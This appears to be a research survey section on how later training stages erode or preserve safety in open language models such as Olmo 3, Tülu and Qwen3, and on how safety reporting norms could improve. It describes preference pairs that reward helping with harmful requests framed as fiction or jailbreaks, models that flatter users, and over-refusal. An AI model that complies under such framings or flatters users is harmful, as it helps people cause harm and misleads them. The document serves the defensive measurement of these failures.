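Developers have good reason to read a sample of the data before training, since they can learn something about how the model will behave. If the mix has clear refusals of harmful requests, the model will probably refuse more of them. If it has few harmless examples, and especially few that resemble harmful ones, the model is likely to over-refuse. If some groups of people appear mainly in hostile conversations, needless refusals may well affect those groups. If many preferred answers are harmful or confused, developers should expect the model to learn some of both.

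However, they concern only the direction of a change. No study here offers a way to calculate an unsafe rate or an over-refusal rate from a list of datasets, and the experiments give good reasons to doubt that one exists. The rates depend on the training method, the rest of the mix, and how far refusals spread to subjects outside the data. Side effects such as agreeing with stereotypes are even harder to predict, because a developer would first have to think of them.

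Reading the data carefully isn't an easier substitute for a safety test either. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 conversations to learn what one part of one dataset contains. XSTest has 450 prompts, and a program can run and score them.

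## How later training steps change safety when nobody checks

Training meant to make a model more helpful or better at reasoning can also change how it handles harmful requests. In Olmo 3, the open recipe that outsiders have studied most closely, these later changes are small compared with the improvement from the first stage, but on one benchmark they still double the finished Instruct model's unsafe rate. A team that tests only an early version, or relies on tests of the model it started from, would miss this increase.

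Researchers have known since 2023 that further training can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took models that already refused harmful requests and trained them on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. The models became more willing to help with harmful requests, though less so than models trained on harmful examples. The researchers suggested that a model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness.

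Those experiments started from assistants that had already been trained. The same loss of safety might not occur with an open recipe, because its developers plan the stages together and can put safety data in several of them.

### Olmo 3 from stage to stage

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a version of Olmo 3 from each training stage, so anyone can test them. Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7-billion-parameter versions: the base model, three stages each of the Instruct and Think branches, and five "RL-Zero" models, which go straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. Each version answered 436 SORRY-Bench prompts and 1,200 AILuminate prompts once. The table shows unsafe rates for the base model and the two main branches. The last column comes from SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is much stricter than Claude Haiku 4.5.

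| Version | SORRY-Bench, Claude Haiku | AILuminate, Claude Haiku | SORRY-Bench, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 14.2% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% | 24.1% |
| Think after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 34.9% |
| Think after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% | 34.6% |

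SFT produced nearly all the safety improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both branches, whichever benchmark or judge the researchers used. Reinforcement learning mostly brought it down again, but on AILuminate the Instruct model's rate rose slightly further.

The Instruct model scored 3.0% on SORRY-Bench after SFT and 3.9% at the end of training, which looks like no real change. The difference is about four prompts, and the SFT version also scored 3.9% when Latif and colleagues ran it a second time with the same settings.

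The increases in the other two columns are harder to dismiss. On AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% to 9.8%, or about 60 more unsafe answers, while the repeat run differed by only 0.6 points. Chance in the choice of prompts could explain a gap of about two points, but not five. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, the rate rose from 14.2% to 24.1%, compared with 14.7% in the repeat run. A developer who had used only SORRY-Bench with Claude Haiku as the judge would have concluded that safety did not change after SFT.

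The RL-Zero models varied far more. On SORRY-Bench, the base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0%, compared with 10.3% for the RL-Zero model trained to follow precise instructions, 35.1% for the mathematics one, and 55.7% for the general one. All five RL-Zero models started from the same base model, so the choice of tasks and rewards can make a model much safer or much less safe.

Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so needless refusals may account for some of the Instruct model's low rates after SFT.

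### Whether reasoning is to blame

The final Think model had a higher unsafe rate than the final Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the two branches differ in many other ways. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which reuses Olmo 3's data to adapt models to a West African language, counts 26,706 safety pairs in the Instruct branch's DPO data, or 10.3% of it. The Think branch's share is about 6%. Ettinger and colleagues also gave the Instruct branch pairs labeled by a GPT judge, extra multi-turn conversations, and preference data adjusted to favor shorter answers. The gap between the branches already existed after SFT, before these DPO differences could have an effect, so the SFT data probably matters too.

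Qwen3 models allow a cleaner comparison because users can switch thinking on or off without changing the model. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes in both modes.

| Qwen3 size | Both benchmarks, Claude Haiku: off | On | SORRY-Bench, own judge: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 68.8% | 82.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 50.6% | 72.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 53.2% |
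| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.1% | 58.6% |

Unsafe rates were higher with thinking on at every model size. For the 8B model, the difference was only 1.7 points with Claude Haiku as the judge (p = 0.0535, just short of significance at the 5% level), but 21.5 points with SORRY-Bench's judge. The gap also grows to between 5.2 and 13.4 points, depending on model size, if harmful detail in the visible reasoning counts as unsafe.

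This experiment used the same weights in both conditions, so it isolates the effect of thinking before an answer, but not the effect of training a model to reason. Thinking is therefore a plausible cause of part of the gap between Olmo's branches. Measuring how large a part would require training two models on the same requests and safety data, one with written reasoning and one without.

### Tracing the loss to preference pairs

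About a tenth of the Instruct branch's preference pairs are meant to teach the model when to refuse, yet DPO made it refuse less. Two studies by Goodfire, a company that researches the internal workings of AI models, help explain why.

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied the earlier OLMo 2 7B in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). They noticed that the DPO version complied with some harmful requests when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The SFT version refused these requests even with the added instruction, and both versions refused them without it.

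To find the training pairs responsible, they compared two directions in the SFT model's internal activity. Let $a(y)$ be the average activity while the model processes an answer $y$. The change in behavior is $v$, the average of $a(y_{\text{DPO}}) - a(y_{\text{SFT}})$ over prompts where the two versions respond differently. A training pair pushes the model in the direction $d = a(y_w) - a(y_l)$, from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The score for each pair is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

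$$\text{score} = \frac{v \cdot d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model in the direction it moved, and a negative score means a push in the opposite direction. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO, and measured harmful answers to 120 new prompts.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
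| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following, and no rise in over-refusal |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove answers from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

The results of retraining on the altered data are strong evidence that these pairs caused much of the change. Goodfire concludes that many were mislabeled, though some of the labels are defensible. In one high-scoring pair, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected one is a refusal, a choice many people would agree with. In a pair at the other end of the ranking, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a sarcastic review of a children's television show. Labels like these can look reasonable individually, but large numbers of them can teach a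 model to help spread false information about a competitor.

Scoring pairs this way requires a trained model whose behavior has already changed. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict the changes before DPO, using Dolci, the collection of post-training data behind Olmo 3. Its Instruct preference set has about 260,000 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then analyzed the preference pairs in four steps:

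1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match a recognizable concept such as refusing or citing scripture.
2. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise.
3. They grouped related features into concepts and pairs with similar content into topics. Averaging the counts for a concept's features gives each pair $i$ a score $u_i$.
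4. For each topic $B$ and concept, they compared the average score inside the topic with the average outside it:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B}(u_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B}(u_i).$$

Suppose the refusal concept averages −0.3 in pairs about fiction and +0.1 in the rest. Then $\Delta = -0.4$, and DPO will probably teach the model to refuse less when a request involves fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

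After running DPO, Bhalla and colleagues compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between concepts ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method, which predicts how the model will respond to particular kinds of prompt, accounted for 58%. These are good results, but they describe shifts in internal features on prompts from Dolci itself, so the researchers still had to run HarmBench and XSTest to measure how much less safe the model had become.

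The analysis found pairs in which the preferred answer helps with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's less technical account, reports that many use fiction as an excuse. One prompt describes a world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The SFT version of the model refused a question about an illegal weapon modification presented as research for a thriller, but after training on such pairs, the model tried to help.

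Some of these pairs may have come from the recipe's labeling rule. Ettinger and colleagues built the Instruct pairs with the same rule they used for the Think model, which always labels the large Qwen 3 model's answer as better. The large Qwen model complied with most of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, and whenever it complied and the small model refused, the rule would label compliance as better. This is an inference from the recipe, and checking each pair's source models could confirm it.

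Bhalla and colleagues found the same loss in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B, and Olmo 3.1 32B. All four models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, an improvement that an unsafe rate doesn't measure. The Olmo 3 7B result agrees with that of Latif and colleagues, who used different prompts and judges.

DPO doesn't always have this effect, since models trained on UltraFeedback stayed about as safe as before.

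Outsiders could trace the loss only because the institute had published the individual pairs and the model after each stage, as its own account notes (Ai2, 2026). Few developers release this much. With only the finished model, Goodfire could have measured how often it complied but could not have found the pairs responsible.

### Repairing a model after the fact

Bhalla and colleagues tried several repairs. The most reliable was reward shaping, which changes the reward that DPO implicitly gives each answer:

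$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows an unwanted concept, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the sign encourages a concept such as refusal. This method was the only one that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without adding needless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in general ability. A large enough $\lambda$ can teach the model the opposite of what it would otherwise learn, while removing pairs can only stop it from learning something.

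The other fixes were less reliable. Adding a refusal signal to the model's internal activity during training worked poorly at first, because the model learned to respond less to the signal. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behavior during training so that the model doesn't adopt it as a habit, did not consistently improve safety.

Narrower problems were even harder to fix. DPO on Dolci also taught the model to invent web links on sensitive topics, to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and to write fan fiction in which fish die from a character's flatulence. When the researchers removed matching pairs, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount, and they didn't return to their earlier level. The fan fiction persisted, probably because the SFT data contained many more examples. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*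 likewise found that removing SFT examples often failed to remove a behavior from Olmo 3 7B, with refusal as the main exception.

These mixed results are a reason for caution about Goodfire's summary that removing the faulty data removes the fault. The company is building the method into a product. In the paper, reward shaping improved safety more consistently than removing data did.

Latif and colleagues repaired a finished model without looking for the cause. VibeThinker-3B is a small reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-3B. Its unsafe rate on 200 harmful prompts, counting the reasoning as well as the answer, was 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for the model it came from. Their method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on ten prompts, and moves the weights $\theta$ towards the copies that did best:

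$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, \hat g_t - \alpha\lambda\,(\theta_t - \theta_0).$$

The direction $\hat g_t$ comes from the scores, and the last term pulls the weights back towards the released model $\theta_0$. With the settings used, each step undoes 0.5% of the weights' distance from $\theta_0$. Training used only 30 different prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the released model, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, which could be chance. But the same judge model scored both the training and the test, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also had no adequate test of over-refusal, so the repaired model may refuse more harmless requests.

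### Safety training that lasted

Some safety training survives later work on helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied models that act through tools such as medical records or file systems. The ToolEmu benchmark has 144 tasks for such models. One language model simulates the tools, so mistakes cause no real harm, and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

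Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut had expected helpfulness training to make safe models unsafe. That experiment wasn't possible at first, because all four models he planned to train already behaved unsafely, with safety scores of 1.39 to 1.74 before any further training. They tended to act at the first opportunity instead of checking. He therefore used DPO to make them safer, then ran DPO again for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

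$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S \to H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)}.$$

$S$ stands for safety training, $H$ for helpfulness training, and $S \to H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training. If a model scores 1.2 after $H$ alone, 2.7 after $S$ alone and 2.46 after $S \to H$, persistence is (2.46 − 1.2)/(2.7 − 1.2), or 84%. The measured average across the four models was also 84%, with individual results between 64% and 105%.

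In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, even when they were trained for both.

Plaut trained each model on half the tasks and tested it on the other half, with a different model as the evaluator. But the study covers only one benchmark, one training algorithm and four fairly small models. Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak, which would make any earlier training look durable.

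### Whether the findings conflict

Plaut presents his result as a new line of research rather than a contradiction of the work on chat models. The two sets of experiments measured different things.

| | Olmo 3 and Dolci | ToolEmu |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the safety test | Mostly harmful | Mostly legitimate, but risky to carry out carelessly |
| Unsafe behavior | Helping with the request | Taking a risky action without checking |
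| Later training data | Includes pairs that prefer compliance to refusal | Pairs ranked by helpfulness, which had almost no correlation with safety |
| Result | Fewer refusals of harmful requests after DPO | 84% of the safety gain remained |

The training data may explain much of the difference in results. Dolci contains pairs that directly reward behavior the safety data was meant to discourage. The ToolEmu helpfulness pairs did not reward such behavior overall, so the second round of DPO was less likely to undo the first.

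Some of the disagreement also comes from how the change is calculated. On AILuminate, SFT lowered the Olmo Instruct model's unsafe rate from 35.4% to 4.8%, and later training raised it to 9.8%. The final model therefore also kept 84% of the improvement, although the comparison here is with the base model, not with one trained only for helpfulness. It is accurate to say either that most of the safety gain persisted or that the unsafe rate doubled. The second description is more useful to someone who runs the model. Out of 1,000 similar harmful requests, the final model would help with about 98 instead of 48.

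Thinking also had opposite effects in the two settings. Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B helped with more harmful requests when thinking was on. Plaut found that thinking raised the same model's safety score on ToolEmu from 1.55 to 1.74, and the 14B model's from 1.67 to 1.80. Both results make sense if thinking helps a model carry out any request more carefully, harmful or not. A developer whose model will both chat and use tools therefore can't rely on a refusal test alone. The four models that scored poorly on ToolEmu had all had safety training from their developers.

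## How reporting norms could change

The Allen Institute for AI's first open recipe, in June 2023, included no safety tests, and its third, in November 2024, included six. Other groups could do the same, but the institute's later work shows that the habit of testing for safety can weaken. Leaderboard operators, toolmakers, reviewers, model hosts and lawmakers could each make safety results harder to leave out.

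### How one institute added safety tests

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first Tülu models. The version posted in June 2023 tested knowledge, reasoning, coding, multilingual ability and open-ended instruction following, but not safety. A revised version added a section on "potential risks and harms", which used ToxiGen to test for toxic text and TruthfulQA to test for common falsehoods. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS 2023. The conference's reviewers may have asked for the new section, or the team may have decided to add it on its own.

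The new test immediately showed large differences among 13-billion-parameter models trained on different SFT datasets. The share of toxic answers to hateful prompts ranged from 0.1% for Tülu to 92.0% for a model trained on coding examples. The team suspected that its least toxic models had simply learned to refuse anything slightly toxic, but ToxiGen doesn't measure needless refusals. The team also left the safety results out of the overall average.

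In *Camels in a Changing Climate* (November 2023), Ivison, Wang and colleagues moved ToxiGen into the main results table for Tülu 2 and made it one of the seven scores in the average. They also ran it on other developers' models, including Zephyr, whose developers had set safety aside.

| 7-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval win rate | Toxic answers on ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 86.3% | 64.0% |
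| Tülu 2 with DPO | 85.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 87.3% | 0.0% |

The three models have almost the same chat score. Tülu 2's developers copied Zephyr's DPO method and used the same preference dataset, so the toxicity gap between those two probably comes from their base models and SFT data. ToxiGen doesn't test whether a model helps with crimes, but a user choosing between these models would surely want to know about Zephyr's 64% toxicity rate. Zephyr's users learned of it only because another team's standard results table included a column for toxicity.

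The institute's next papers kept ToxiGen. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the institute's first fully open model family, used the Tülu suite and highlighted four tests, including ToxiGen. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues added XSTest, which also penalizes needless refusals, and made safety one of six equally weighted categories.

That weighting could change a team's choice of preference data. Training on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes lowered the six-category average from 56.8 to 54.7, but without the safety category, the average would have risen from 49.8 to 52.2. A team using the five-category average would have counted the Arena votes as an improvement.

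### Six tests in Tülu 3, then a weaker habit

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) named safety as one of the core skills to improve and chose six benchmarks to guide development.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 450 | Unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them |
| HarmBench | 321 | Direct harmful requests, including copyright |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 | Harmful requests inside well-known jailbreak templates |
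| JailbreakTrigger | 400 | Thirteen methods of attack |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | Harmful and harmless prompts written like attacks |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 | Plain and adversarial prompts, some from real users |

Lambert and colleagues used the WildGuard classifier to judge whether each answer was a refusal, and they published the results for every training stage. The 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 at the end, still well above the 75.2 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Do-Anything-Now jailbreak test, its score fell from 88.3 to 62.0. Readers can therefore see that the recipe compares well with its rivals and that its later stages made the model easier to jailbreak.

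The six results count as one score out of twelve in the paper's main average, so safety had half the weight it had in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. It could still change a ranking. For the largest models, Lambert and colleagues give averages with and without safety. DeepSeek V3 leads Llama 3.1 405B Instruct by 79.0 to 78.1 without it, and falls behind when it is included. (The table gives DeepSeek's second average as 75.9, but its rows work out to 78.3. Llama's is 79.0, so the order changes either way.)

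Lambert and colleagues also report that they had "no unseen safety evaluation". For every other skill, they set aside benchmarks and didn't look at the scores until development was over, to see how far their choices had overfitted to the benchmarks they already used. Olmo 3 partly closed this gap by adding four more safety benchmarks to the original six, apparently without using the new ones in development.

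In other ways, safety became less prominent in Olmo 3. The overview table for the flagship model lists 16 benchmarks but no safety row, and the ten safety results appear further into the paper. Safety scores were also missing from the experiments used to choose the preference mix, as they had been for the SFT mix. Ettinger and colleagues removed one type of prompt at a time and compared scores on nine benchmarks. Without safety prompts, the average score fell from 54.3 to 51.0 and the AlpacaEval score from 45.4 to 35.4.

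By April 2026 the habit had lapsed in one of the institute's own papers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) applies the Olmo 3 post-training data to a model with a different architecture. It compares the new SFT and DPO models with the old ones on knowledge and reasoning, but leaves the architecture's effect on safety to future work. The institute already had a test suite and had published ten safety results a few months earlier. A norm that depends on each team remembering it can easily lapse, even among people who helped create it.

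| Release | Safety tests | Place in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu, first version (June 2023) | None | – |
| Tülu, revised version (2023) | ToxiGen | Separate section, outside the average |
| Tülu 2 (November 2023) | ToxiGen | One-seventh of the average |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (June 2024) | ToxiGen, XSTest | One-sixth |
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | Six benchmarks | One-twelfth |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Ten benchmarks | Reported, but not in the overview table |
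| Olmo Hybrid (April 2026) | Effect of the new design not studied | – |

### How a shared suite passes the habit on

Safety results are easiest to leave out of a methods paper, but *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes one. The paper examines whether a model can improve by learning from answers no better than its own. Its hypothesis is that DPO needs only a difference in quality between the two answers in a pair.

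One experiment started with Tülu 3's prompts and 8-billion-parameter SFT model. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected answer, replacing GPT-4o labels that would cost about $10,000. Across 11 benchmarks, the new model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the model trained on Tülu 3's own preference data.

Geng and colleagues used the Tülu 3 test suite, which included safety tests, to compare the two recipes directly. They put the six safety results in an appendix.

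| Preference data | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |

The recipe with the best capability average, Qwen 3B over 1.5B, has the lowest safety average. The abstract and main text report the 11 capability benchmarks, so a reader who stops there won't see the low safety score. If safety had counted as a twelfth score, as it did for Tülu 3, the recipe's lead would have shrunk from 0.4 points to less than 0.2.

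The 3B Qwen model resisted only 49.0% of Do-Anything-Now jailbreak prompts, whereas the 1.5B model resisted 77.7%. In the appendix, Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO made the student easier to attack by training it to favor the 3B model's answers over the 1.5B model's. They also suspect Tülu 3's prompts, because Tülu 3's own preference data lowered safety too.

The method soon spread. Olmo 3's developers built preference pairs the same way, and DPO on those pairs reduced refusals of harmful requests. The appendix didn't prevent that, but it put the risk and a plausible cause on record before Olmo 3 came out, which a paper without safety tests could not have done.

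The case is weaker evidence that a suite changes outside researchers' habits, because Geng and several colleagues worked at the Allen Institute for AI, and Hamish Ivison also worked on Tülu 3. A better test would be to look at papers from unconnected groups that use the Tülu 3 suite and count how many report its safety results.

### Safety columns on leaderboards

Leaderboard operators can measure safety without persuading each developer to do so, because they can download an open model and test it themselves. Authors seem to report the scores that popular leaderboards include. RewardBench, which ranks reward models, has a safety category, and the only safety figure in *RLHF Workflow* is a RewardBench score. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard originally had four tests, including TruthfulQA, and Zephyr's developers reported the same four. The leaderboard's second version, in 2024, used six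 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, but neither version tested how models respond to harmful requests.

These two examples suggest that the choice of column matters, since neither RewardBench nor TruthfulQA measures how the finished assistant responds to harmful requests. They can't prove that a column causes reporting, because authors may have wanted those numbers anyway.

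HELM Safety, Stanford's public ranking, tests final models on harmful requests and includes XSTest. But it is separate from HELM's capability rankings, so a developer can promote a chat score without looking at it. Leaderboard operators would do more by listing an unsafe rate and an over-refusal rate next to the chat score. They could also leave a model unranked until it has both rates.

Including safety in a single average score gives developers a stronger reason to care about it, as the Arena example shows, but it also lets them make up for a poor safety score with a better mathematics score. Reporting safety in a separate column avoids this problem. Developers can still tune a model to the safety prompts, so leaderboard operators would need to replace some of them regularly.

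### Tests that run by default

Evaluation software influences which tests a busy team runs. The Allen Institute's tool, OLMES, lets developers repeat a published Tülu 3 test with a one-line command. OLMES builds on a tool many open developers use, the Evaluation Harness from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. If the maintainers of such tools included a short safety test in the standard set for chat models, developers would have to choose deliberately to leave it out.

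Even the institute ran Tülu 3's safety tests on separate code, adapted from an older safety tool. The split has a practical reason. A multiple-choice test needs only the model and an answer key, while a safety test also needs a judge model, which means more memory, another download and another version to track.

Maintainers could reduce the burden by choosing one small open judge and fixing its version. Developers could still switch the test off, so the tool should print "safety: not run" in the results table instead of leaving the row out. Readers can easily overlook a missing row, and an author who wanted to hide the printed one would have to delete it deliberately.

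No one appears to have tested how much a default like this would change reporting. A maintainer could run a simple experiment by turning the tests on for a random half of new users and comparing how many in each group later publish a result. Until someone does, the best evidence is the Delta Learning appendix.

### Reviewers and conference checklists

Reviewers can ask for a missing test while the authors still have the models and a reason to reply. Feuer and colleagues have urged reviewers to demand broader tests than a chat score. When a paper releases an assistant or compares ways to train one, reviewers could ask the authors to report unsafe and over-refusal rates before and after the new method, or to state in the abstract that they didn't measure them.

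Conferences have tried to change reporting habits before, with mixed results. For its 2019 meeting, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged authors to submit code. The organizers reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half the year before to nearly three-quarters. The checklist and the code policy were introduced together, when sharing code was already becoming more common, so it's hard to say how much either contributed.

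In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on their work's broader impact. Researchers who studied these statements found that they varied widely in length and depth. The following year, the conference replaced the separate statement with checklist questions about societal impact.

A reviewer can check a reported unsafe rate, much as they can check code, whereas authors asked for reflection can write a paragraph that nobody can call wrong. The current NeurIPS checklist has a question about whether authors describe safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, but none about whether they tested the released model. It also allows the answer "not applicable", which a team that sees its model as a research artifact could choose in good faith.

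Submission checklists could include the question "If you release a chat model, where in the paper do you report its unsafe rate and over-refusal rate?" Authors could answer with a page number or "not measured." Reviewers would need to treat "not measured" as a limitation and not as grounds for rejection, or authors will look for the easiest benchmark that meets the requirement.

### Required fields in model cards

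Hugging Face could require a few safety fields when a developer uploads a chat model. At present a developer can publish a model with no card at all, and the site's card template has a section on risks that authors may fill with a general warning. The required fields could be short:

- the exact version of the model that the developer tested
- the harmful prompts, the judge and the unsafe rate
- the harmless prompts and the over-refusal rate
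- "not tested", as an acceptable answer to either of the last two

Allowing "not tested" as an answer lets a student or hobbyist comply in a few seconds. It also makes the omission searchable, so anyone could count untested models directly instead of estimating their number from keywords, as researchers have had to do. A company looking for a model to deploy could also filter out untested ones.

The main threat is that a developer who retrains a model may copy the old card, including its unsafe rate. Hugging Face could deal with this automatically by tying each result to a fingerprint of the model's files. When the files change, the old result would stay visible but be labeled as the parent model's, and the new model's field would revert to "not tested".

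A developer could also make up a safety score. Publishing the answers and the judge's labels would make that risky, because anyone could rerun a sample. Some answers contain dangerous instructions, so the developer could share those only with researchers who ask.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act is the most developed law that applies to general-purpose models, but it imposes few requirements on most open recipes. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Providers must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026.

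Models released under a free and open-source license, with public weights and information about their design and use, are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption removes the requirement on evaluation results but keeps those on copyright and training data, so an open developer can comply fully without running a safety test.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", whose providers must run and document adversarial tests. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. For Olmo 3 7B, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, that gives

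$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}.$$

This is above the $10^{23}$ that the Commission's 2025 guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but about a fortieth of the level at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk.

Many recipes start from another developer's base model. Under the same guidelines, a developer who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. For Olmo 3 7B, a third is about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. SFT for the Think version used 45.4 billion tokens, or about $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations by the same estimate, which is less than 1% of pretraining computation. Even if an outside team added reinforcement learning that used ten times as much computation as SFT, it would remain well below the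 threshold.

The threshold makes sense for duties such as summarizing the pretraining data, which a small team can't do for a model it didn't train. But it fits safety badly, because even a few hours of fine-tuning with little computation can greatly change how often a model helps with harmful requests.

Lawmakers could keep the open-source exemption but make it conditional on developers publishing two rates for the final model or stating that they measured neither. To spare small experiments, they could limit the condition to models above a certain number of downloads. A developer might choose an easy benchmark, so the law would have to refer to a list of accepted tests that a standards body could update. The documents that providers now prepare for the AI Office don't have to be public, and a rule that sends results only to a regulator would do little for someone choosing a model to download.

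### What a minimal suite costs

Cost is a poor reason to skip a basic safety test. Suppose a team wants to compare the SFT, DPO and final versions of its 8-billion-parameter assistant. It runs HarmBench (321 prompts), Do-Anything-Now (300) and XSTest (450) on each version, which makes 1,071 prompts per version and 3,213 answers in all. A small open classifier and a commercial model each judge every answer.

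The estimate below assumes that each answer is 500 tokens long and that the judge's input is 800 tokens, including its instructions. It assumes that one H100 graphics processor generates 2,000 tokens a second when handling many prompts at once, and processes 5,000 tokens a second when running the judge. It also assumes that the commercial judge costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and generates 50 tokens per verdict.

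| Step | Amount | Time or price |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answers | 1.6 million tokens | 13 minutes |
| Open classifier | 3,213 calls, 2.6 million tokens | 9 minutes |
| Commercial judge | 3,213 calls, 2.6 million tokens read | $3.40 |

The computation costs less than a dollar at $2 per H100 hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3. Allowing two hours, to cover loading models and repeating failed runs, raises that to $4 and the cost of the whole suite to less than $8. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before each answer and the judges read the reasoning too, the total rises to around $30. By comparison, Zephyr's training run took 32 to 64 processor-hours, which would cost $64 to $128 at the same price.

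One obstacle to adding a safety column to a results table is that older models have no safety scores. Researchers could add the missing scores for ten earlier 8-billion-parameter models for about $25.

Staff time costs more than computing. Someone has to install the tests, check that prompts reach the model in the right format, and read some answers to see whether the judges' verdicts make sense. Reading 200 answers at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours. A team can save time by reading mainly the answers the judges disagree on, plus a small random sample of the rest. The whole job takes a day or two for a first paper and much less for the next one. That is a burden for a student close to a deadline, but it is small compared with the effort of building a recipe.

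### How large a change 450 prompts can detect

A cheap test is useful only if it can detect changes that matter. Suppose a team tests two models on separate sets of $n$ harmful prompts, and their true unsafe rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the gap has to be at least about

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which guards against false alarms, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of success.

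| Unsafe rate before | Smallest reliable increase, 450 prompts | Smallest reliable increase, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 points | 7.9 points |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 9.9 points |
| 30% | 8.8 points | 13.4 points |

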